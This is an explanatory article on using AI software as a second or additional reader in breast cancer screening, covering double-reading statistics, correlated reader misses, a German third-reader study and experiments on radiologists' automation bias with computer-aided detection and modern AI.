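# How an AI Second Reader Should Work with Radiologists in Breast Screening

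## Double reading and why two independent readers find more cancers

Breast cancer screening uses regular X-rays, called mammograms, to look for cancer in women who have no symptoms, because treatment works better when cancer is found early. Most European programmes have two trained readers judge every woman's mammograms, because each reader catches some cancers that the other overlooks. This is called double reading. In the United States, one reader is the norm. Some programmes now give part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI) software that scores mammograms for signs of cancer. How much a second reader adds, whether a radiologist or AI, depends on how often both readers miss the same cancers.

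### From the X-ray room to the biopsy

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes the Scottish service, which invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. A standard examination consists of two images of each breast, one from above and one from the side. Readers go through the images later, in long lists, with each woman's earlier mammograms for comparison if she has any. Each reader decides whether to recall her for further tests.

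*Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) compared how Sweden, England and Norway act on the two readings. In all three countries, if both readers pass the mammogram, the woman returns to routine screening. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small meeting (often called a consensus conference) decides. If both want a recall, most English centres recall the woman without further discussion, while Sweden and Norway discuss the case first.

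Most women recalled after screening do not have cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 examinations in a Dutch region that used no arbitration, so either reader alone could have a woman recalled. The radiologists recalled 3,540 women. Most needed only more imaging, such as extra X-ray views or ultrasound, but 1,372 had a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample, and 698 had cancer. Four in five recalls were therefore false alarms, and three quarters of the women with a false alarm did not need a biopsy.

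Women who are not recalled get no further test, so nobody yet knows which of them have cancer. Some of these cancers surface before the next invitation, for instance because the woman notices a lump. These are called interval cancers, and the Dutch region had 162 of them, or 1.6 per 1,000 examinations. An interval cancer is not necessarily a reader's mistake. For *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, two experienced radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms, all officially normal, of 729 women who were later diagnosed with cancer. They sorted the cancers into three groups: those the screening readers should have acted on, those with signs too slight to act on, and those invisible even to someone who knew the diagnosis.

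### The basic measures

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and a single reader flags 443 of them.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 398 | 443 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,542 | 9,557 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not flag, here 9,542 of 9,940, or 96%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged women who have cancer, here 45 of 443, or about 10%. Programmes also report a detection rate, here 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women.

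Because cancer is rare among the women screened, small changes in specificity affect many people. For every 10,000 women screened, a one-point drop in specificity means about 99 more false alarms, while a one-point gain in sensitivity finds less than one more cancer on average. Any reader can raise sensitivity by flagging more mammograms, but this lowers specificity. An AI makes the trade-off explicit because it gives each mammogram a score, and the programme chooses the score above which the AI flags, called the operating point.

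Calculating PPV and the detection rate requires results only from the women who came back for tests. Calculating sensitivity also requires counting the 15 women whose cancer the reader did not flag, and a programme can find those whom nobody recalled only by waiting for interval cancers to appear. Studies that do not wait undercount missed cancers and so overestimate sensitivity.

### Four places for an AI

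An AI can replace the second human reader, with its recall opinion counting as one of the two readings. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, modelled a version of this on 306,839 past UK examinations. The software's opinion stood whenever it agreed with the first human reader, and a second human read the rest. Reading work fell by 42.5%, while the detection rate stayed about level, at 8.0 per 1,000 against 8.1. A retrospective study like this cannot show how many extra cancers the software would find, because no hospital had done further tests on the women whom only the software flagged.

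An additional AI reader replaces neither human reader. It picks out some of the cases they judged normal and sends them for further review. This arrangement is meant to find more cancers and saves no reading time. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested it prospectively in Germany.

In decision support, the radiologist sees the AI's marks or scores while reading the mammogram. This produces a single joint opinion, and the software's influence on it is hard to separate out. In triage, the screening programme uses the AI's score to decide how many people read a mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial combined triage with decision support.

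The AI gives the programme a separate assessment to compare with a human reader's only when it acts as a second or additional reader. The arithmetic of double reading applies directly to these two roles.

### What a second reader adds

Two human readers find more cancers than a single reader, though the gain is smaller than one might guess. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, studied 805,206 English women and found that only the second reader detected 627 of the 7,055 screen-detected cancers, or 8.9%. In the Dutch region, only the second reader detected 82 of 698. von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, had separate assessments from both readers for 54,808 women around Copenhagen and counted interval cancers for two years. Sensitivity was 65.6% for the first readers, 61.6% for the second readers,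 and 72.0% for the pair after arbitration.

In the Dutch data, second readers added less than might be expected from an independent reading. Of 866 cancers, including interval cancers and a handful that radiographers picked up, first readers flagged 616 (71%) and missed 250. Second readers caught 82 of those 250, or a third. They came from the same team and had not seen the first opinion, so they might have been expected to catch about 71%.

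A short formula accounts for the gap. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two sensitivities, so that the readers miss 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂ of the cancers. If a miss by one reader makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, the misses are independent, and the share that both miss is the product of the two. If the readers tend to miss the same cancers, the covariance of their misses comes on top:

share missed by both = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + covariance

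*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* has the term in this form. The covariance is easier to grasp through the correlation ρ, since

covariance = ρ × √[s₁(1 − s₁) × s₂(1 − s₂)]

Two readers who each find 75% of cancers will both miss 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of them if their misses are independent. If their misses correlate at 0.4, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.1875 = 7.5%, and the joint miss rate rises to 13.75%. Among the 60 women with cancer in the table, one reader misses 15, two independent readers miss about 4, and two readers with correlated misses miss about 8. At a correlation of 1, the second reader finds no additional cancers and the pair still misses 15. In principle the correlation can also be negative, and at −⅓ these two readers would never miss the same cancer, so together they would find all 60.

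When real radiologists read in pairs, their misses are more correlated than 0.4. Gommers and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 3.2 million examinations, including data on interval cancers, and used it to simulate reading by one radiologist and by random pairs, where a cancer counted as detected if either reader flagged it. With pairs, sensitivity rose from 60.5% to 68.0% in Sweden, from 78.7% to 85.4% in England and from 69.5% to 80.7% in Norway. The formula gives correlations of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for these rates. If the misses in Sweden had been independent, pairs would have reached a sensitivity of 84%.

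The correlation also depends on which cancers are counted. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 English women whose second reader had not seen the first reader's opinion. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at that screen, in the interval afterwards, or at the next screen, normally three years later. By this definition 6,856 women had cancer. Both readers had passed 2,925 of them, and the readers' cross-tabulated decisions give a correlation of about 0.8. Many of the later cancers were presumably not visible on the original mammograms, but two readers who correctly passed such an image are still counted as both having missed a cancer.

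### Why readers miss the same cancers

Most of the correlation probably comes from the images. Suppose 40 of the 60 cancers are easy, and any reader has a 95% chance of finding each one, while 20 are hard, with a 35% chance. Average sensitivity is again 75%. If two readers work without influencing each other, they will both miss an average of about 0.1 easy cancers and 8.45 hard ones, or 14% of the total, which is what a correlation of 0.43 would produce. The model of Gommers and colleagues likewise gives each reader a fixed tendency to flag and each case a random difficulty, and the shared difficulty alone produces the agreement between readers. The model reproduced individual readers' rates almost exactly. It was less accurate for how often pairs disagreed on cancers (correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 with the observed rates), partly because few pairs had read many cancers together.

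Dense breast tissue is one known source of difficulty because it looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. In the Danish data, the sensitivity of double reading fell from 77.9% for the fattiest breasts to 47.2% for the densest, and each reader's own sensitivity also fell.

Readers also examine images in similar ways. They learn the same signs from similar teaching, based mostly on cancers that somebody had found. The screening studies do not measure this effect on its own, but a laboratory test shows the extreme case. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes data on a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. One test found nine of ten cancers. If the errors were independent, calling a patient positive when either test was positive should have raised sensitivity to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the repeat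 test missed the same patient. Ten cancers are very few, but they illustrate how running the same method again mostly reproduces its errors. Software extracts its patterns from images in a different way, which is the main reason to hope it will help. The software in the German study had also been trained on cancers that readers had previously missed.

In the CO-OPS trial in 46 English centres, having the second reader take the day's list in reverse order did not affect cancer detection, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Two readers who go through the list in the same order may both be tired, and so least attentive, for the same women. The reversal was meant to make any lapses fall on different women.

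In the strict form of double reading, neither reader sees the other's opinion, and the second reader is called "blinded". Many programmes are less strict. Scottish second readers start out blinded but can choose to look, and most centres in the English trial did not blind them at all. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used this variation to compare blinded with unblinded reading in 1.12 million women. Among women at their first screen, when the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if able to see that decision and in 69.8% if blinded. When the first reader had passed a woman, the second reader recalled 2.3% either way. English second readers seem to have copied some of the first readers' recalls but not their passes.

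Where disagreements go to arbitration, a second reader who copies a recall does harm, because women flagged by both readers usually skip arbitration. The English results fit this explanation. Blinding the second reader was associated with fewer recalls (3.96% against 4.16%) and a higher PPV (22.1% against 20.6%), while sensitivity differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The comparison is observational, and some of the difference must come from the centres themselves, because first readers, who have no earlier opinion to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded.

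A Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, points to a bigger effect. Sensitivity was 83.1% with blinded second reading and 75.5% with unblinded. The region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, so copying a recall could not have changed anyone's outcome. The lost sensitivity must have come from second readers who did not flag a finding after seeing that the first reader had passed the mammogram. The English data do not show this pattern, and different recall habits in the two countries may partly explain the discrepancy. Both results favour blinding, though for different reasons.

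Readers seem to defer more to a colleague with more experience. Among 81 Scottish reader pairs, de Vries and colleagues found closer agreement when the first reader had more years of experience than the second, and looser agreement when the second reader had more. They could not tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion. Closer agreement was not associated with lower detection rates, but the study had no data on interval cancers, which could have revealed missed cancers. A radiologist who sees an AI's output before deciding can be swayed in a similar way, an effect known as automation bias.

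### The price in false alarms

Counting a flag from either reader, which statisticians call the OR rule, increases false alarms as well as the number of cancers found. In the example above, one reader wrongly flags 398 of the 9,940 women without cancer. Two such readers would together wrongly flag 780 if their errors were independent. If their false alarms correlate at 0.5, close to what the decisions in Quinn and colleagues' data imply, they wrongly flag about 590 women, including about 380 flagged by only one reader.

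Fanshawe and colleagues explain that agreement between two tests lowers the pair's sensitivity among people with the disease and raises its specificity among people without it. The ideal second reader would therefore miss different cancers from the radiologist but flag the same harmless shadows. An AI whose errors are entirely different from the radiologist's will find more cancers but also add false alarms.

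Arbitration is meant to remove the false alarms that a second reader adds. In the English cohort of Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, and the two readers together flagged 6.19%. Arbitration then spared about 17,000 women a recall, which lowered the final rate to 4.08%, below that of a single reader. In an Irish study reported in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, 1.3% of 187,333 examinations went to a panel because the readers disagreed. The panel sent 60% of those women back to routine screening, and the women it recalled accounted for 9.4% of all cancers diagnosed. The Dutch region, which had no arbitration, recalled 530 more women without cancer to find its 82 extra cancers.

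Arbitration also misses some cancers. In the Danish data, nine women were diagnosed with cancer within two years of a mammogram that the first reader had flagged but arbitration had cleared. The gain from a second reader therefore depends on arbitrators recognising the true flags among the many false ones.

### An AI as third reader in a German screening unit

The study by Lehnen and colleagues is one of the few where we can apply the arithmetic to human and machine readers of the same mammograms. Between August 2023 and February 2024, they enrolled 15,372 women at six sites of one screening unit; 16 were lost to follow-up, leaving 15,356 for analysis. Two of ten radiologists read each examination without seeing any AI output. Transpara, a commercial AI program, scored the same images from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 counted as a flag. Every case that a radiologist or the software flagged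 went to arbitration by both readers and a programme director, who could then see the software's result.

The women had 115 confirmed cancers. The average radiologist flagged 76.5% of them, the two radiologists together flagged 91.3%, and the software alone flagged 88.7%. One radiologist plus the software would have found an estimated 96.5%, averaged over the readers.

If their misses were independent, two radiologists who each find 76.5% of cancers would together find 94.5%. The observed 91.3% implies that their misses had a correlation of about 0.18. For one radiologist plus the software, independence predicts 97.3%, and the estimated 96.5% implies a correlation of only about 0.06. On these figures, the software's misses overlapped less with a radiologist's than another radiologist's did, but that explains little of its advantage. Even at a correlation of 0.18, the radiologist and software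 would have found 95%. Most of the gain comes from the software's higher sensitivity, which is partly due to its flagging more women (1,223, against 887 for the average radiologist). The estimates are also uncertain, because one radiologist plus the software would have missed four or five cancers where two radiologists missed ten, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

Ten cancers were found only by the software. One was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form still confined to the milk ducts. The other nine were invasive and "Luminal-A-like", meaning they had hormone receptors, lacked the growth-promoting protein HER2 and were dividing slowly. Five measured a centimetre or less. Four were purely lobular cancers, a type that tends to distort the surrounding tissue without forming a clear lump. The software flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study,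 and the average radiologist flagged 7.

Finding cancers of this sort does not always benefit the woman, because some slow-growing tumours would never have troubled her in her lifetime. The same concern applies to the second human reader. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that cancers detected only by the second reader were smaller, of lower grade and more often in situ than the rest. Cancers that the first reader misses tend to be faint, and faint cancers are often slow-growing.

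The software missed 13 cancers, all of which the radiologists had caught. Seven of the eleven invasive ones scored 9, just below the threshold for flagging a case. Another got the top score, but for a spot in the right breast when the cancer was in the left. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, a fast-growing type that lacks both hormone receptors and HER2 and so has fewer treatments. Three of those four scored 7 or lower and appeared as plain dense patches without calcium specks or distortion. The software flagged 8 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, and the average radiologist flagged 10. Chance could easily produce a gap of two cancers, and Lehnen and colleagues note that the MASAI trial found more cancers of the aggressive types with AI, even though low-risk cases had one human reader instead of two. The finding is best taken as a reason for larger trials to count missed triple-negative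 cancers separately.

As an additional reader, the software raised arbitration cases from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. Each extra cancer found required about 86 more arbitration cases and 15 more recalls. The share of recalled women who had cancer (PPV) fell from 15.2% to 13.7%. If the software had replaced one radiologist as the second reader, it would have produced an estimated 1,848 arbitration cases and 704 recalls, slightly more recalls than with two radiologists.

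### Sensitivities that are too high

Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not follow the women long enough to find interval cancers, a flaw that affects all the German sensitivities. Its 115 cancers are only those that at least one of the three readers (two radiologists and the software) flagged and that arbitration did not dismiss, so the three readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition.

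In the English CO-OPS trial, first readers' measured sensitivity depends greatly on which cancers are counted. Where second readers were blinded, first readers found 3,066 of the 3,355 cancers that screening detected, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. Including the 768 interval cancers that Cooper and colleagues counted over three years lowers this to about 74%. Quinn and colleagues also included cancers from the next screening round and found that first readers had recalled 51% of the women with cancer.

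The German unit's figures can be roughly corrected. Lehnen and colleagues cite estimates that the national programme, which uses double reading, had a sensitivity of 70 to 72% in the years up to 2016. If the true sensitivity of the unit's two radiologists was 71%, they found 105 of about 148 cancers, and no one found 33 of the 148.

| Reading | Cancers found | Share of 115 known cancers | Share if there were 148 |
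|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 88 | 76.5% | 59% |
| Software alone | 102 | 88.7% | 69% |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 91.3% | 71% |
| One radiologist plus software | 111 | 96.5% | 75% |
| Two radiologists plus software | 115 | 100% | 78% |

Adding 33 shared misses does not change the order of the rows, and the software still finds more cancers than the average radiologist. But the correlation between two radiologists rises from 0.18 to about 0.52, close to the values from Sweden, England and Norway. The correlation between radiologist and software rises from 0.06 to about 0.55, so the software no longer appears independent.

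This calculation assumes that no reader flagged any of the 33, which may underestimate the software. Oberije and colleagues found that a different program flagged 41.2% of the interval cancers in their UK data, all in women whom double reading had not recalled. Transpara may likewise have flagged some of the hidden German cancers before arbitration dismissed them. To determine whether an AI's misses are less correlated with a radiologist's than another radiologist's are, researchers would need data on interval cancers in the same women and a record of every reader's original opinion.

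## How AI output changes what a radiologist sees and decides

A radiologist who sees an AI's output before deciding may start to miss the same cancers as the software. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

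Automation bias can lead to two different errors, which AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) calls commission and omission. In an error of commission, the AI flags a harmless shadow and the radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of it. In an error of omission, the AI leaves a cancer unmarked and the radiologist, who would otherwise have found it, passes the mammogram. (Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, by overruling a correct suggestion.)

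Both errors depend on what the radiologist would have decided without the AI. A radiologist who misses a cancer the AI didn't mark might have missed it anyway, because many of the same cancers are hard for both people and software to detect. To measure automation bias, researchers need readings of the same mammograms with and without the AI output, and some of the best-known studies lack them.

### Computer-aided detection in the clinic

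Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms is much older than today's AI. The US Food and Drug Administration approved an early form, computer-aided detection (CAD), in 1998. CAD marked possible calcium specks and dense patches, and the radiologist decided whether any deserved attention.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested CAD on the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom later had an interval cancer. CAD placed 340 marks, nearly three per woman. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 women, and at least one site in 73 of the 89 women without cancer. Nineteen radiologists read the images with and without the marks. With the marks, they recognised the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%.

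US clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) quickly once insurers paid for it. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. The paper puts the yearly cost of CAD at more than $400 million.

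The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice, led by Joshua Fenton, found many more false alarms with CAD. It covered 43 clinics, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002 (NIH, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms*, 2007). With CAD, recalls rose by 32% and biopsies by 20%, without a clear effect on early detection. Fenton's team estimated that there were 156 false recalls for each additional cancer found with CAD. The American College of Radiology objected that the software had not caused radiologists to find fewer cancers, and that the study could not show how many they would have missed without it (ACR, 2007). Fenton's later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms again found lower specificity and positive predictive value with CAD, and similar sensitivity for invasive cancers (Yee, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, 2011).

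An English randomised trial reported more favourable results for CAD. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). But the trial compared CAD with a second reader, so it could not isolate how CAD's marks affected the reader who saw them.

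Lehman and colleagues then analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and found that CAD did not improve anything they measured. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. The marks were no longer associated with extra recalls in these clinics. But among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without.

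Errors of omission would produce this pattern, but this result is weak evidence for them. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because it comes from a subgroup. The radiologists also read different women's mammograms with CAD than without it, and they may have used CAD more for the difficult ones.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

An earlier English experiment came closer to separating the software's influence from the difficulty of the images. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) built on a trial in which 50 readers had judged 180 mammograms with and without CAD, with no significant difference on average. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know how often readers make mistakes when the software does, but CAD had missed only about 16 cancers in the trial.

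They therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, had marked only the wrong place in 11, and had put no marks on the other 9. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with CAD and were told to study the films before looking at the marks. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

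| Type of case | Readers without CAD | Readers with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Normal, with marks | 87% | 92% |
| Normal, no marks | 88% | 94% |

Readers who never saw the CAD marks did 44 percentage points worse on the unmarked cancers than on the correctly marked ones, because the unmarked cancers were harder. With CAD, the gap was 60 points. Comparing results with and without CAD suggests that the software lowered readers' performance on unmarked cancers by 25 points, so it doesn't explain the full 60-point gap.

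Even the 25-point difference may overstate the effect of the missing marks. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer of the normal cases, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the 9-point difference on correctly marked cancers reflects that reluctance, about 16 points remain for the missing marks. Six experienced readers later examined the cancers knowing the answers, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Without those cancers, the figures for unmarked cancers become 54% and 33%, still a difference of 21 points.

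Alberdi and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because CAD had not marked it. In the second case, they would have been using CAD to judge findings, though it was designed only to point them out. The original trial offers some support for this, since readers who were unsure about a normal mammogram tended to move closer to the correct decision with CAD. The reassurance that helps a reader avoid recalling a healthy woman can also lead them to dismiss a cancer.

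The readers did not reliably notice that CAD performed much worse on the new set. It missed two thirds of the cancers, about twice the share it missed in the trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

A radiologist can reasonably take some reassurance from an unmarked mammogram. In each of the trial's three sets, CAD left one or two of about 20 cancers unmarked, and 6 to 11 of about 40 normal cases, so the absence of marks cut the odds of cancer to roughly a third of what they were. For the software in the German screening unit, a score below the threshold cut the odds to about an eighth, counting only known cancers. The better the software, the more reassuring an unmarked mammogram should be. But if the AI is the second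 reader, the programme already counts its opinion, so a radiologist who also relies on that opinion counts it a second time.

An average can hide such effects. The original trial found no overall change with CAD. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and concluded that CAD had helped the readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases and hindered those who were better.

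### An experiment with simulated advice

Modern AI gives far fewer false alarms than CAD and often attaches a score or category to its findings, so a radiologist has more reason to trust it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how far radiologists trust AI by asking 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means highly suspicious. Each radiologist saw a suggested category and a heatmap, supposedly from a new AI system but actually simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

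| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch calls the effect of wrong AI suggestions on highly experienced radiologists surprising. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists, now a standard illustration of automation bias, compares accuracy on 12 mammograms shown with wrong suggestions to accuracy on a different set shown with right ones. Nobody rated either set without suggestions, so the gap does not measure how much harm the wrong advice did. If the 12 were harder, accuracy on them would have been lower even without it. Alberdi and colleagues also found a 60-point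 gap between cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong, and 44 points of that gap were present when the software was not used. *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the Dratsch experiment with strong internal validity because each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions. This design controls for differences between radiologists, but not for differences between mammograms.

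The direction of the radiologists' mistakes is better evidence that the AI influenced them. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists leaned towards it much more than the other two groups did (4.0 on the experiment's measure of bias, against 2.4 and 1.2). According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill with BI-RADS at two.

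A small study of brain scans supplies the missing baseline, at least for errors of commission. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both times. This suggests that experience protects readers from being misled by false alarms.

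The error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than in real screening. The German unit's software misclassified 7% of the women, nearly always by flagging someone without a known cancer. The pooled results in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* are similar, with 10.8% false positives and 0.12% false negatives at one common threshold. It is hard to tell which way this distorts the experiment. Frequent errors might teach radiologists to distrust an AI, while an AI that is almost always right gives them little practice in catching its mistakes.

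### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same readers judged mammograms without and with commercial AI software. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with software from the company Lunit, which outlined every region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

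On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, or about 10 cancers found compared with five or six. Unlike the gap in the Dratsch experiment, this difference was measured on the same images. The readers were experienced, so experience may protect radiologists from being misled by an AI's false flags but not by its missing marks.

The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI, down from 0.47. Taib and colleagues attribute the missed lesions to reduced search (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems a small change to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected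 the readers in their study had done.

Readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, whereas automation bias would predict more recalls. On these 14 cases, median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader correctly passed five or six of the women instead of three. The cases were evidently difficult even without the AI. The AI's scores may explain part of the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software outlined three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. A low score may make a region that already worried the reader look less worrying. If so, these readers were following the AI when they dismissed its flags, because a low score on an outlined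 region amounts to advice not to recall.

Alternatively, readers may have recalled fewer women in the second round for reasons that had little to do with any particular mark. That alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The design cannot rule this out, because everyone read first without the AI and then with it, so practice and memory of the cases may have contributed. The trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed avoided this problem by randomising the order.

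Some evidence supports a general shift of this kind. Readers who know that a test set contains many cancers tend to recall more women than they would in a clinic, and AI may reduce this tendency. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with a high proportion of cancers, sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28% with AI, and average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. However, Taib and colleagues found that readers' gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, which counts against this explanation. If the readers had simply become less careful in the second round, their gaze should have changed on the correctly flagged cancers too.

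The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The estimate comes from 14 hand-picked cancers, one company's software and readers with little previous experience of using AI. Two sessions also could not show whether radiologists lose skill over years of working with it. Two thirds of the Nottingham cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a screening programme. This difference matters for attention because people miss more targets when targets are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

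### Better accuracy from a narrower search

A Dutch eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), found that AI helped the radiologists. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. The software marked suspicious regions and scored them from 1 to 100.

Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. A general reluctance to recall could not have caused both increases, because it would have lowered sensitivity.

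The radiologists' fixations also covered less of the breast with AI (9.5%) than without it (11.1%). They spent longer looking at the cancer site (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4), and the total reading time hardly changed. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers explains that low scores probably reassured the radiologists, while high scores prompted them to take a second look.

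A narrower search is efficient if the AI has marked the right place, and dangerous if the cancer is somewhere else. The Dutch and Nottingham results may reflect the same behaviour with different mixtures of cases. Suppose the AI marks a share *a* of the cancers. Radiologists who see its output find more of the marked cancers and fewer of the unmarked ones, and overall

change in sensitivity = *a* × gain on marked cancers − (1 − *a*) × loss on unmarked cancers

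In the Nottingham set, the AI had marked 65% of the cancers. If readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the rest, their overall sensitivity falls by 11 points, and they would need to gain 17 points on the marked cancers to offset it. The German unit's software flagged 89% of the known cancers. At that rate, the same fall lowers overall sensitivity by less than 4 points, and a gain of about 4 points on the marked cancers would offset it. An AI can thus make radiologists much worse at detecting the few cancers it misses and still raise their average sensitivity.

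In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares the Nottingham study with one published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists at detecting cancer. He attributes the different results to who was reading with the AI. Some readers do use the output more thoughtfully than others. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output sometimes did so because it had highlighted something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. But according to the formula, results could differ even if the readers did not, because the same person, reading in the same way, would do better with AI on one set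 of mammograms and worse on another.

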